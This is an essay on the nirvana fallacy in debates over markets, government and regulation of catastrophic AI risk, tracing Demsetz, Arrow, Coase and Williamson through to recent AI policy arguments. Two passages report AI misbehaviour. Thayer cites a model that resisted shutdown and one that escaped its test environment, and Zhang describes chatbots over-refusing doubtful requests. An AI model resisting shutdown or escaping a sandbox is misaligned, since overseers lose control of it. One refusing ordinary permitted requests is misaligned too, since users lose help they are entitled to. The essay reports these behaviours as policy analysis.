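# The Nirvana Fallacy in the Debate over Markets, Governments and AI Risk

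## Demsetz's argument and the terms of the dispute

The nirvana fallacy is the mistake of judging a real institution against an ideal one, finding that the real one falls short, and concluding that some real alternative should replace it, without having examined that alternative. The economist Harold Demsetz described the mistake in 1969, in an article about who should pay for research. He called it the "nirvana approach", and other economists later changed the label to "nirvana fallacy", as Econlib's *Harold Demsetz* notes. People usually commit it by listing the faults of a market and inferring that the government should step in. But a person who infers from the faults of a government agency that the market would do better, without looking at the market, makes the same mistake.

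Opponents of AI regulation now make Demsetz's charge against people who want governments to control the most dangerous AI systems. The dispute uses a few terms from economics.

### Market failure, government failure and related terms

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. Factory smoke is the standard example. The owner and the customers agree on a price without consulting the neighbours, who breathe the smoke.

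A market failure is a case where voluntary exchange leaves people worse off than some attainable alternative would. Externalities are one common cause. Another is the difficulty of charging for a thing, which FEE's *If Markets Fail, Governments Fail Harder* (2016), an article from a free-market publisher, illustrates with a lighthouse. Every passing ship can steer by the light whether or not its owner has paid, so each owner has a reason to leave the bill to the others, and the lighthouse may never go up. (The history is less tidy. Private parties built and ran about 75% of the lighthouses on the English coast in 1820, because they could collect fees from ships entering harbour.)

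The word "attainable" was not in the original definition of market failure. Marciano and Medema (2015), in *Market Failure in Context*, trace the term to Francis Bator of MIT, who in 1958 judged markets against the solution to a "maximum-welfare problem", meaning the best outcome that a theorist could calculate. By Bator's definition, a market can fail even when nobody knows how to do better, whereas the stricter definition requires that something better be within reach. The two meanings are easy to confuse, and Demsetz's complaint is largely about that confusion.

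A government failure occurs when state action leaves people worse off than some attainable alternative would. An official who awards a building contract to whichever firm pays the largest bribe will probably get the public a worse or more expensive building.

Public choice is the study of how voters, politicians and officials respond to incentives, as buyers and sellers do. *The Nirvana Approach*, a chapter from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian free-market think tank, takes an example from a 1988 textbook by Joseph Stiglitz. Most of the benefit of US rice subsidies went to rich rice farmers. A fixed payment to each farmer would have been more efficient, but Stiglitz thought it politically awkward because voters could have seen who was getting the money. A public choice economist would add that the farmers gain enough to lobby hard, while each taxpayer loses too little to notice.

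### Arrow on invention

Demsetz criticized Kenneth Arrow's paper *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow had asked whether a competitive economy puts the right amount of resources into invention. He thought it would put in too little, for three reasons.

One is risk. Nobody can fully predict what a research project will yield, and people who cannot pass the risk on to others tend to invest less. Arrow imagined an ideal economy in which they could always pass it on by trading "commodity-options", contracts to deliver, say, a quantity of wheat if the rains are good and nothing if they are not. He observed that real economies have only partial substitutes, such as shares and insurance.

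Inventors also capture only part of what their work is worth. Suppose elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat. To collect the full value of that discovery, the inventor would have to charge everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance, and the next researcher who tests related metals because of the result. Patents cannot cover all of these uses. Selling the knowledge without a patent is no easier, because a buyer cannot judge its value before learning it and has no need to pay afterward.

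The last reason is that knowledge costs almost nothing to share once somebody has produced it. It is therefore best used when its price is near zero, but at that price nobody profits from inventing. Any price that rewards the inventor keeps some people from using the invention.

Arrow concluded that private firms, left to themselves, would spend too little on research "(as compared with an ideal)", and that the shortfall would be worst in basic research. He therefore argued that the best allocation would need public money, or money from another body "not governed by profit-and-loss criteria".

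Arrow saw problems with this remedy. In his closing pages he asked how a government would decide how much to spend and how it would get value for the money. He wanted somebody to study the motives behind government decisions, and he cited an argument by Charles Hitch, an economist at the RAND Corporation, that governments are biased against risky research, the same fault Arrow had just found in private firms. But he raised these doubts after stating his conclusion, and he did not revise it.

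### Demsetz's reply

Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, attacked Arrow's step from finding fault with the market to favoring government financing. Arrow had examined only free enterprise, and Demsetz wrote that nobody can learn whether government financing would do better "solely by examining the free enterprise solution". The Fraser Institute chapter compares Arrow to a figure skating judge who watches the first of two contestants and, on that basis alone, gives the prize to the second. Demsetz acknowledged Arrow's closing doubts but complained that they had not led Arrow to reconsider the verdict against the market.

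Demsetz then generalised his argument by contrasting two approaches. In the nirvana approach, the analyst treats the choice as one between an ideal and an existing, imperfect arrangement, and calls the existing one inefficient wherever it falls short of the ideal. In what Demsetz called the comparative institution approach, the analyst chooses between arrangements that could really exist and asks which would cope best with the problem, given their flaws.

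This second kind of analysis can still use ideals. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes the passage in which Demsetz allows an ideal as a yardstick, provided that the analyst compares every practical option with it and picks the one that seems likely to fall least short. Suppose an ideal research system would produce benefits worth 100 and the market produces 70. The nirvana analyst recommends a public programme on the basis of that gap of 30 alone. For Demsetz, the analyst also needs to estimate what the programme would produce once real legislators had funded it and real officials had run it. The recommendation is right if that figure is 80 and wrong if it is 60.

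Demsetz thought the nirvana approach especially prone to three errors, and he accused Arrow of each.

*The grass is always greener* is the error of assuming, without examining an alternative, that it would do better than the existing arrangement. Demsetz's example was Arrow, who inferred from private underinvestment that public finance was needed.

*The free lunch* is the error of counting a gap as waste while ignoring what it would cost to close it. Arrow had pointed to the missing markets in commodity-options. Demsetz answered that if running such a market costs more than people would gain from the trades, then its absence wastes nothing. (He reasoned in the same way about risks that insurers leave uncovered.)

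*The people could be different* is the error of calling an arrangement inefficient because it would work better if people had other tastes or responded differently to incentives. Hazlett's *The Nirvana Fallacy in "Hipster Antitrust"* quotes a later book in which Demsetz described the error as assuming that "people will respond to incentives differently from the way they are responding". Arrow counted people's dislike of risk against private enterprise, but government employees dislike risk too, and politicians dislike the risk of losing office. Demsetz's example was the post office, where better service looked technically possible and economically promising, but politicians held back because improvements might put postal workers out of a job.

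None of this shows that governments should stay out of research, and Demsetz did not say that it did. He granted that there may well be an arrangement that handles risk more efficiently than markets. But Arrow "has not demonstrated it", he wrote, so the allegation of inefficiency "certainly is premature" (quoted in Farmer Hayek's *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions*, 2015). Demsetz established that the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes a replacement, who has to say something about how it would work.

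Demsetz favoured markets when he applied the rule. Near the end of the article he was content to recommend abolishing legal monopolies, because a government can abolish them and the competition that would replace them works in fairly predictable ways. He thought nobody could yet make such predictions about the government bodies that economists proposed as substitutes for markets. That judgement rested on the evidence in 1969 and could change with new evidence. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, calls Demsetz's 1967 paper on property rights a perfect example of the nirvana approach that Demsetz criticised.

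### Pigou and Coase

Economists had made the same point well before 1969. One was Arthur Pigou of Cambridge, who is usually associated with the opposite view, that the state should correct markets wherever they go wrong. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou did see a prima facie case for intervention wherever self-interest directs the wrong amount of resources into an industry. But he added that the case remains only prima facie until we have examined the agencies that would intervene. He thought it was not enough to compare real private enterprise with "the best adjustment that economists in their studies can imagine", because real authorities are vulnerable to ignorance, pressure from organised groups and corruption. He had published nearly identical words in 1912, and AIER, another free-market institute, counts him among the founders of the public choice critique because of them.

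FEE quotes the same warning but leaves out the argument that followed it. Pigou listed four weaknesses of parliaments and town councils as overseers of industry: voters choose their members for other purposes, the membership keeps changing, their territory seldom matches the area an industry serves, and elections expose them to pressure. He argued that specialist commissions, with expert members on long appointments, could largely avoid all four, citing the US railway commission as an example. He concluded that governments had become fitter to intervene than they used to be. Readers who know the later literature on regulatory capture, in which an industry wins over the agency that oversees it, may find him too hopeful about commissions. Yet he supported intervention after examining the proposed alternative, which is the kind of argument Demsetz asked for.

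Ronald Coase was the more direct influence. Hazlett reports that Demsetz liked to joke that he had published Coase's most famous paper many more times than Coase had. In that paper, *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Coase objected to economists who compare laissez faire with "some kind of ideal world". He wrote that, whatever the ideal is, "we have not yet discovered how to get to it". He proposed starting from something close to the existing situation and asking whether a given change would make things better or worse in total.

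One of his examples shows why the total matters. A factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year to its neighbours, and the textbook remedy is a tax equal to the damage. A device that stops the smoke costs $90 a year, so the owner installs it to avoid the tax and saves $10. But if the neighbours could have avoided the harm for $40 a year, by moving or taking precautions, the tax has led to $50 a year of unnecessary spending. Had the neighbours' precautions cost $95, the tax would have given the better result, so the size of the damage alone doesn't determine which arrangement is better.

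Coase took the same approach to regulation. Government administration is expensive, it operates under political pressure and without competitors, and its general rules will be applied to some cases they do not fit. He thought it may still improve on the market, particularly where a harm such as smoke affects so many people that private bargaining over it would cost too much. He also expected that doing nothing would fairly often be the best option. He believed that economists overrated regulation, but conceded that this belief "does not tell us where the boundary line should be drawn". To draw it, he wanted detailed study of how markets, firms and governments had dealt with such harms.

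### The quarrel over AI

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system causes or enables mass death, very large economic loss or human extinction. For instance, a system might help an attacker make a dangerous pathogen, or act in ways its developers did not intend and could not stop. Most of the people harmed would have had no say in the decision to build or release the system. The risk is therefore an externality, and it could affect an enormous number of people, which is the condition Coase thought most favourable to regulation.

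The advocates in this dispute favour state action against catastrophic AI risk, such as compulsory safety tests or a licence to train the largest models. The critics oppose such action, or most proposed forms of it. Both labels cover a range of views. A critic may think the risk real and serious, accept that courts should award damages for harm, and still oppose a licensing agency.

The critics' charge closely follows Demsetz's argument. They argue that advocates of regulation show that competing developers will take less care than an ideal society would want, then assume a regulator that understands the technology, acts in time and resists lobbying. The regulator a legislature would actually create might overlook dangerous systems, delay useful ones and protect large companies from small rivals.

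Advocates reply that they have made the comparison, and that markets handle this kind of harm unusually badly for three reasons. The damage could exceed everything a developer owns, and beyond that point the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer no further reason to take care. Private insurers may refuse to cover the harm, in which case no insurer has a financial stake in the developer's precautions. The harm could also be permanent, in which case nobody could learn from the accident and do better next time.

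All of these are claims about what happens when the state stays out. They can show that the market's shortfall is large, but not how an actual agency would perform, which Demsetz said Arrow had left out. They do affect how good the agency has to be. When the expected loss is very large, a regulator that removed even a small part of it could justify considerable cost and clumsiness, as long as it did not make the danger worse.

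## What a valid comparison of markets and governments requires

Written out in steps, the argument that Demsetz attacked runs like this:

1. The market's result falls short of the best result anyone can conceive.
2. An ideal government would do better than the market.
3. Therefore the actual government should act.

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, because the second premise is about an ideal government and the conclusion is about a real one. The missing premise is that the real government would do better than the market. Economists could easily overlook this premise because they took it for granted. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Oliver Williamson (2009) quotes a colleague's caricature of traditional policy analysis, in which an "omnipotent, omniscient, and benevolent dictator" makes the policy. The conclusion would follow if such a dictator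 were in charge.

Standard advice about natural monopolies shows how much people can overlook when the premise is left out. A natural monopoly is a business, such as a water company, that one firm can run more cheaply than several. Economists have long suggested that the government make the firm charge only what it costs to supply one more unit, and cover the resulting loss with a subsidy. In the textbook that the Fraser Institute chapter quotes, Stiglitz pointed out that this advice ignores any harm done by the taxes that pay for the subsidy. It also assumes that the government knows how large a subsidy the firm needs. If officials overpay, or the taxes discourage enough work elsewhere, the public could lose more than it gains from cheap water.

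The repaired argument is longer:

1. Left alone, the market would produce a result worth M.
2. The actual government, with the officials and information it has, would produce a result worth G by taking a particular measure.
3. Adopting and running the measure would cost C.
4. G minus C is greater than M.
5. No other available measure would do better still.
6. Therefore the government should take this measure.

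Fabella and Fabella (2016), in *Re-thinking market failure in the light of the imperfect state*, distinguish "proto-failure" from "market failure". A proto-failure is any case where voluntary exchange does worse than some technically possible arrangement. They reserve "market failure" for a proto-failure that the state in question can correct at a net gain. A perfect state could correct every proto-failure, so the two terms would cover the same cases. With real states, a proto-failure is necessary but not sufficient for a worthwhile intervention.

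Under Fabella and Fabella's definition, the same market can fail in one country and not in another, because the result depends on what each government can do. They note that the textbook definition gives the same result in Djibouti as in Berlin. They also quote Pigou, who in 1935 wanted economists to judge the government of a particular country at a particular time.

### What the charge leaves open

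A person who commits the nirvana fallacy has failed to support their conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. Suppose somebody argues that the city should run the buses because the private ones are often late. This is a bad argument because the speaker hasn't studied how the city is likely to perform, but the city might run the buses very well. A critic who wants to show that it would not has to study the city's likely performance too.

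The charge of committing the nirvana fallacy also creates no presumption in favour of markets, and people who favour markets can face it too. Cole makes the charge against Demsetz's own 1967 paper on property.

Demsetz wanted to explain why private property tends to replace common property. One of his cases was an indigenous people in Canada who hunted animals for fur. If anyone may hunt anywhere, each hunter has a reason to take too many animals. The community could agree on limits, but Demsetz assumed that every member would have to consent, so a single holdout could block the deal or demand payment to join. He concluded that private ownership was better. Cole objects that Demsetz spent most of the paper on the cost of introducing rules for the commons and made no effort to estimate the cost of dividing it into private holdings. Dividing it would have meant drawing boundaries, settling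 rival claims and keeping trespassers out. Cole adds that Demsetz may still have been right about the virtues of private ownership, but that his analysis was not enough to show it.

The legal scholar Neil Komesar made a similar complaint about Richard Posner, a leading figure in the economic analysis of law. According to a review of Komesar's 1994 book *Imperfect Alternatives*, he accused Posner of "single institutionalism" for choosing between markets and courts by looking only at how well markets work.

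These writers can still use ideals, since Demsetz allowed an ideal as a yardstick provided it was applied to every practical option. In the earlier research example, the ideal is worth 100, the market 70 and the public programme 60, so the market is better by 10. If a theorist describes an ideal worth 150, the shortfalls grow from 30 and 40 to 80 and 90, but the market is still better by 10. The choice of ideal therefore doesn't affect the comparison when both options are measured against it. But an analyst who measures only the market can make the market's shortfall as large as he likes by imagining a better ideal.

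Coase trusted ideals less than Demsetz did. In a 1964 passage that Cole quotes, he conceded that thinking about an optimal system can suggest improvements, but he called its general influence "pernicious" because it distracted economists from how the alternatives would work in practice.

The choice of criterion also matters because it can change the ranking. Cole lists several possible criteria, including total welfare, the position of the worst-off, and what people are able to do with their lives. If one arrangement creates more wealth and another leaves the poorest better off, two careful analysts can choose differently without either committing a fallacy. Cole asks only that they say which criterion they are using.

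### The circularity objection

The comparative method has its own weakness, which Demsetz's remarks on insurance illustrate. Arrow had complained that insurers leave some risks uncovered because of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. A factory owner with full fire insurance, for example, has less reason to check the wiring. Demsetz replied that moral hazard is a cost of providing insurance like any other. Mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because it would cost too much to dig up, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason. He thought the same "may" be true of uninsured risks.

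He was similarly cautious about Arrow's missing commodity-options, and only supposed that they would cost more than they were worth. The Fraser Institute chapter goes further and calls the absence of many such contracts "a market success", on the ground that markets weed out goods whose costs exceed their value. But this claim needs evidence that the contracts do cost more than they are worth. If the only evidence is that nobody trades them, the argument is circular. It infers from the missing market that the costs are too high, then uses those costs to justify the market's absence, and the same reasoning could justify the absence of any other market.

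Dahlman (1979), in *The Problem of Externality*, extended this reasoning to conclude that pollution is already at its optimal level if arranging a reduction would cost more than the reduction is worth. Suppose smoke from a steelworks dirties the washing at a nearby laundry. The laundry's owner could pay the steelworks to make less smoke, but arranging the deal would cost more than the clean washing is worth, so she puts up with it. Dahlman applied the same logic to Los Angeles. If residents find it too expensive to bargain with the polluters, then, "the funny smell notwithstanding, the optimal level of pollution has been achieved".

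"Optimal" here means Pareto optimal, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, which is to say that no available change would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Calabresi (1991), in *The Pointlessness of Pareto*, argued that every society always meets this standard, or is about to, because nobody would object to a change that hurt no one, so people would have made it already. He concluded that the standard is useless as a guide, not that the existing state of affairs is desirable, since whatever exists meets the standard, however bad its origins.

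If survival is proof of efficiency, this applies to government policies too. A wasteful subsidy that survives because taxpayers find it too expensive to organise against it is as "optimal" as the smog. The Fraser Institute chapter does not accept this consequence. It treats American rice subsidies as evidence that government is inefficient, but the absence of commodity options as evidence that markets work. Survival can count as proof of efficiency for both institutions or for neither, and anyone who applies it to both has no argument left against government.

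A valid comparison estimates the costs of each option separately. Suppose a factory's smoke does $50 of harm a year to each of 1,000 households, or $50,000 in all, and a filter would cost $20,000 a year. To pay for the filter themselves, the households would have to find one another, agree on shares and enforce a contract with the factory, which would cost another $40,000 a year. They would spend $60,000 to avoid $50,000 of harm, so they do nothing. But an official who can order the factory to fit the filter does not need to negotiate with 1,000 households. If issuing and enforcing the order costs $10,000 a year, the order leaves people $20,000 better off in total. If it costs $35,000, the order leaves them $5,000 worse off. The households' inaction doesn't show whether the order is worthwhile, because it reflects their bargaining costs and not the official's costs.

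Dahlman argued that anyone who calls an externality a market failure is assuming that the government can do better, and that pure analysis cannot prove this assumption. He still thought that Coase's approach could give governments an important role.

Williamson, himself a transaction-cost economist, acknowledged that economists could explain any state of affairs after the fact by invoking some transaction cost (a cost of finding partners, bargaining or enforcing agreements), and that this had given the idea a bad name. He therefore set two conditions. The costs have to differ between the options, because a cost that is the same for all of them is no reason to choose one over another. The theory also has to predict which arrangements people will choose, so that data can contradict it. He cited a review that had counted more than 800 empirical tests by 2006, with broadly favourable results.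 But the theory was first developed to explain when a firm makes a part itself and when it buys the part from a supplier, and Williamson thought that governments still made too little use of it in designing public agencies.

Economic theory offers another way to break the circle. An analyst can accept an obstacle as real and ask whether the market does as well as the obstacle allows. In *The Welfare Economics of Moral Hazard*, Arnott and Stiglitz compared competitive insurance markets with the best outcome possible given moral hazard, and found that the markets fall short except in certain limiting cases. So it is not enough to say, as Demsetz does, that moral hazard is a cost like any other. A government that cannot see how carefully people guard against fire might still improve matters by subsidising fire extinguishers. But this shows only that a well-chosen subsidy could help. The argument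 for intervention still needs the missing premise that a real legislature would choose the subsidy well.

### Williamson's remediableness test

Williamson turned the demand for a real comparison into a test, which he called remediableness. To show that an existing arrangement is inefficient, a critic has to describe a better one that could work in practice, explain how to put it in place, and show that people can expect a net gain after counting the money and effort the change takes. Until someone does this, Williamson presumes the existing arrangement is efficient.

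The cost of switching from one arrangement to another can change which is better. Suppose a town's old water pipes provide a service worth 70 a year, and a modern layout would provide one worth 80. If digging up the streets costs the equivalent of 15 a year, the modern layout yields only 65, so the town should keep its old pipes. A new town, with no streets to dig up, could do better with the modern layout.

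Williamson meant the test to treat public and private institutions alike. He complained that economists had a concept of market failure but no matching concept for the public sector. The presumption can therefore protect an agency as well as a market. For example, someone who wants to abolish a drug regulator has to describe what would happen to unsafe drugs afterwards and count the cost of the transition.

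One difficulty is that the presumption favours whatever came first. An arrangement may pass because experts have looked hard for something better and found nothing, or because nobody has looked, which is much weaker evidence. In a new field, where no alternative has a record, most arrangements will pass because the alternatives have not been studied enough.

Williamson also allowed critics to rebut the presumption by showing that the obstacles to a better arrangement are "unfair". His examples include unfairly discriminatory politics and predatory conduct by a firm, but an investment that an established firm has already made may be a legitimate reason for delay. This exception keeps the test from approving everything that powerful people defend, but it also requires a judgement that no cost estimate can settle. When rice farmers lobby to keep their subsidy, an analyst could count their resistance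 as a cost of reform, in which case the subsidy might pass the test, or dismiss it as an unfair obstacle, in which case the subsidy might fail.

### Komesar on markets, politics and courts

Cole describes how people who skip the comparison switch endlessly between the two institutions, calling for government when they find fault with the market and for the market when they find fault with government. Komesar proposed to avoid this by asking how markets, the political process and the courts would each handle the same problem. He argued that even after people agree on a goal, they still have to decide which of these flawed institutions should pursue it.

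His comparison starts from who takes part in each institution. As Shaffer (2013) summarises the reasoning, markets favour people who are better informed, politics favours organised groups, and going to court is expensive. Each institution therefore neglects some of the people it affects, and how badly depends on the problem.

The best example is a disagreement about land regulation. A rule against building on a marsh can destroy most of the land's value while leaving the owner in possession, and the legal scholar Richard Epstein wanted courts to order compensation for many more losses of this kind. Epstein was worried about majorities who exploit landowners, but Komesar, as Cole reports, thought that most such rules come from small, well-organised groups. When the state compensates the landowner, taxpayers bear the cost and the group keeps its benefit, so it has every reason to lobby for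 more such rules. Komesar also thought that the courts could hear only a small fraction of the claims Epstein's rule would produce, and that a judiciary large enough to hear them all would be a very different institution. He concluded that most landowners might be better off with a faulty legislature than with overloaded courts.

Komesar observed that institutions tend to "fail together". If a harm is spread thinly over millions of people and is hard to trace, the victims will struggle to bargain with whoever causes it, to organise politically and to sue. An analyst who shows that one institution handles such a harm badly should therefore expect the others to handle it badly too, perhaps for the same reason. But they may not be equally bad at it, so the comparison is still worth making.

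The method is hard to apply. It focuses on participation but provides no common unit for measuring it, so two analysts may agree that courts are expensive and legislatures are open to lobbying but disagree about which is worse. The categories are also very broad. Komesar admitted that there was "no magic" about them, and each of the three can take many forms. Coase thought the usual practical question was much narrower, such as whether to amend one provision of a statute. An analyst who concludes that "politics" would handle a problem better than "the market" still has to specify which law and which agency.

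### A checklist

Four questions help in judging any use of the charge, including its uses in the AI debate.

1. *Which options did the speaker compare?* There should be at least two, and each should be specific enough that somebody could set it up. "Regulation" is too vague, since a duty to report accidents and a licensing system would have very different effects.

2. *Did the speaker take each option as it really works?* An agency that never makes mistakes is an ideal, and so is a court that always finds the culprit. It is equally unfair to set the worst agency on record against a typical market.

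3. *Did the speaker count the cost of moving from one arrangement to another?* That cost belongs in the estimate whether the proposal is to create an agency or to abolish one. Demsetz left it out for private property.

4. *Who has to prove the case, and why?* Demsetz put the burden on whoever proposes a replacement, and Williamson's presumption has much the same effect. When the evidence is thin, the burden of proof decides the matter by itself, so it needs a justification. One consideration is which mistake would be worse. If wrongly keeping an arrangement would cost ten times as much as wrongly replacing it, then replacing it is the better bet whenever the chance that the replacement is an improvement exceeds one in eleven.

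## How each side in the AI debate accuses the other

In *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025), the legal scholar Jiawei Zhang applied Demsetz's argument to AI policy. He looked for the three errors that Demsetz had found in Arrow's work in proposals to regulate AI.

### Zhang's three fallacies

*The grass is always greener.* Zhang finds two forms of this error. In one, people want a human to check an AI system's decisions because the system makes mistakes, but they don't ask whether the human would make fewer. He adds that human correction can backfire. Google trained its chatbot Gemini to be more accurate and inclusive, and it went on to produce pictures of a female pope and black Vikings. Zhang puts the error down to "algorithm aversion", a tendency to prefer a worse decision by a person to a better one by a machine. (In an earlier draft, Zhang did not mention algorithm aversion. He was also bolder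 about markets, writing that competition can work better than regulation, where the published version says only that it may, and only for what chatbots say. The argument is otherwise the same.)

In the other form, people compare governments with companies. Some researchers want the state to license AI developers, audit them, or supervise them while they test products in a "regulatory sandbox". Zhang objects that these researchers point to the dangers of AI and the companies' profit motive without explaining why officials would do better, given that governments may lack technical expertise, gather information poorly and react slowly.

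So far this is Demsetz's point, and it is fair. But Zhang also predicts that companies under "sufficient market forces" will keep making their systems safer "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously", citing a book on competition and his own article about chatbots. He says that self-regulation works best when users can see the improvement. By that condition, market pressure should be weakest against the most serious possible harms. Users can see that a chatbot gets dates wrong and switch to another, but they cannot see whether it would help a stranger make a pathogen, and a company that removes this ability is unlikely to gain customers by it.

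Zhang's example of the free lunch fallacy is Article 4 of China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI, which lists the kinds of content AI services may not produce. He reads the list as a demand for zero risk. No company can meet that demand, so companies make their chatbots refuse anything doubtful. Users don't get the answers they wanted, and ChatGPT turns into what he calls "SorryGPT".

The drawback is real, although Zhang does not try to measure it. His claim that the Chinese policymakers did not foresee it is weaker. They may have expected the refusals and thought them acceptable in exchange for control over what people read. If so, they ranked the outcomes by a criterion that Zhang rejects, and Demsetz's argument does not show that they were wrong to do so.

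*The people could be different.* Zhang criticises researchers who want language models to have a legal duty to tell the truth. He thinks they are comparing AI with an imaginary world in which nobody speaks carelessly, when the models learn their carelessness from human writing. He makes a similar complaint about rules that require an AI system to explain its decisions. People can't fully explain their own decisions either, and are good at inventing respectable reasons afterwards, but they are still allowed to make decisions.

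The complaint about explanations works well because it judges two real decision-makers by the same standard. The complaint about truthfulness is less convincing. The error Demsetz identified was to assume away people's tastes and incentives, which an economist usually has to take as given, but a developer can retrain a model. How much more truthful the model can become, and at what cost, is an engineering question, and pointing out that people speak carelessly doesn't answer it.

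Few of these examples concern catastrophic AI risk. Zhang lists bias, misinformation, leaks of personal data, environmental damage and opaque decisions as AI problems that he considers part of ordinary life. Only licensing and auditing overlap much with what advocates propose against catastrophes, and he does not examine any particular licensing plan. He writes that his research "does not challenge any specific proposal conclusion". He wants people who propose a rule to show how AI enlarges a risk that already existed. An advocate could try to meet that test, for example by showing that a model enables an amateur to make a weapon that only specialists could make before.

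### Two other critics

In *Should the Federal Government Regulate Artificial Intelligence?*, Alden Abbott (2024) answered "no, not at this time". His first reason was that AI was already subject to ordinary criminal and civil law. The US Justice Department was investigating landlords who allegedly used software to fix rents, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into partnerships between AI companies.

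Abbott meets Demsetz's standard in one respect, because he describes a real arrangement that would operate if Congress did nothing. But his examples are about competition, where an agency can investigate for years and still repair the harm. He would need other evidence to show that existing law is adequate for catastrophic risks, because much of that law works by making people pay after the harm is done.

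Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is more concerned with which government acts. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, he warned Congress about a confusing patchwork of state laws and asked for preemption, a federal law that would override them. He pointed out that Congress had overridden the states before, in aviation, railways, and food and drug safety, and he credited federal policies of the late 1990s with helping new information technologies spread.

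The older precedents support a national rulebook better than a light one. Congress limited what states may do about aircraft and drugs, but federal agencies certify the aircraft and approve the drugs. If Congress overrode state AI laws and put nothing in their place, the result would resemble 1990s internet policy far more than aviation regulation.

### From a noisy bakery to a global harm

People who normally trust markets can still end up agreeing with the advocates. For example, they can start with a small harm that markets handle well and imagine it getting gradually worse.

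Suppose a bakery's machines keep the neighbours awake. The baker might compensate them with money or free bread, and a neighbour who still minds can sell the house to someone less bothered by the noise. If the bakery's smoke covers the whole city, the baker can't strike a deal with every resident, but a government can limit the smoke without being especially good. Most cities in rich countries have clean air despite the usual faults of their politicians, partly because inspectors can measure the air and find out whether a rule is working.

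If the smoke spreads around the world, one government can no longer deal with it alone, and governments are bad at reaching agreements with each other. If the damage also takes decades to appear, politicians have little reason to act, since they will have left office by then. A homeowner has more reason to plan ahead, because a roof that will fail in ten years lowers the price of the house now, even if the owner plans to sell this year. Politicians cannot sell their offices, so they gain much less from preventing damage that would appear after they leave. The problem is harder still if experts disagree about whether the smoke is harmful at all and few politicians can follow the argument. Catastrophic AI risk roughly combines all of these difficulties.

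Competition makes the problem harder. Imagine five AI companies that each earn $10 billion by racing to build more powerful systems. If all five slowed down, each would earn $7 billion and the chance of a catastrophe would halve, which the owners would all prefer. But a company that slows down alone earns $1 billion, and the danger hardly changes because the other four carry on. So all five race, even though everyone involved can see the danger and would pay to reduce it. An employee who resigns in protest changes even less, since somebody nearly as good will take the job. (The reasoning is weaker for a chief executive, who can move thousands of people and billions of dollars from one kind of research to another.)

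This argument is better than the one Demsetz attacked, because it counts the government's faults as well as the market's. It also fits Komesar's observation that institutions tend to fail together. For example, a harm that is global, delayed and disputed is as hard to legislate about as it is to bargain over. But an advocate who accepts all this has no obvious remedy left.

One suggestion is to let the AI companies collude. Adam Smith warned that people in the same trade seldom meet without plotting against the public, usually to raise prices. A cartel harms its customers by producing and inventing less. But if the product is dangerous, producing less of it may be an advantage, so a cartel of AI companies might slow the race without officials having to understand the technology.

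The suggestion deserves the same scrutiny as any other remedy, and it has serious weaknesses. If four of the five companies slow down, the fifth might earn $20 billion by continuing to race, so each has a strong incentive to cheat. Foreign companies may never join. The members could also become rich and powerful enough to be dangerous themselves.

Collusion is also illegal unless the government permits it. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies that September, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an unlawful agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slower pace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. A cartel would therefore need a legislature or an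 agency to write the exemption, watch for abuse and decide when to end it, even though the proposal was meant to do without those institutions.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute makes a more political version of the case in the Washington Examiner article *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (2026). He argues that conservatives have always accepted some limits on markets, such as antitrust law and protections for children. He cites Amodei's warnings about AI, an experiment in which an OpenAI model resisted being shut down, and an Anthropic model that escaped from its test environment. He also blames late regulation of social media for the power a few companies now hold.

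Thayer accuses libertarians of presuming that any intervention, however narrow, is worse than the problem. If they do, they are committing the nirvana fallacy from the other side. But Thayer does not examine how a government would perform either. He lists dangers and asks for "clear rules around transparency, accountability, and fair access", without saying which agency would enforce the rules or how well. His social media example does compare early with late regulation, but it would be stronger if he could point to a country that regulated early and did better.

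### Salib's charge against the critics

In June 2025 the legal scholar Peter Salib made much the same accusation against the other side, the opponents of AI safety bills, though he did not use Demsetz's term. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, was puzzled by writers who agree that AI could cause a disaster and that narrow laws against such disasters are needed, but then oppose each narrow law that a legislature takes up. He named Kevin Frazier, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, all of whom he admired. He thought they were comparing real state bills with a better federal law that nobody was going to pass.

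The bill before him was New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which the state legislature had just approved. As Salib describes it, the bill covered companies that spend at least $100 million on training. They would have to publish a safety plan for their most powerful models and adopt "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that kills more than 100 people or does over $1 billion in damage. If a company failed to comply, the state's attorney general could sue it for $10 million to $30 million.

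Salib thought that most of the critics' objections, which he did not consider false, apply to every law. All laws contain vague words, all regulators are short of money, and any fixed cost is harder on a small company than on a large one. Anyone who rejects a bill for these reasons would have to reject the federal law too.

He then argued that the critics had missed three things. One was that the bills were already good by the critics' own standards. Small companies were exempt, private citizens could not sue, and developers could choose their own safety measures. The sponsors of California's SB 1047, a similar bill from 2024, had also narrowed it after complaints about vagueness, for example by excluding cases where a model merely repeats information available elsewhere online.

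The critics had also treated conflicting state laws as a present problem. No state yet had a law against catastrophic AI risk, so the first such law could not conflict with another. Other states would find it easier to copy a good law than to write their own, and Congress could still override the states if they passed bad laws.

Lastly, Salib thought Congress would not pass a safety law "anytime soon". The Trump administration opposed AI safety rules, and Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws with no federal safety rules to replace them. He concluded that it makes sense to reject a state bill in favour of a federal one only if you can describe the better law and have reason to expect it. This is close to Williamson's remediableness test, with a state bill in place of the existing arrangement.

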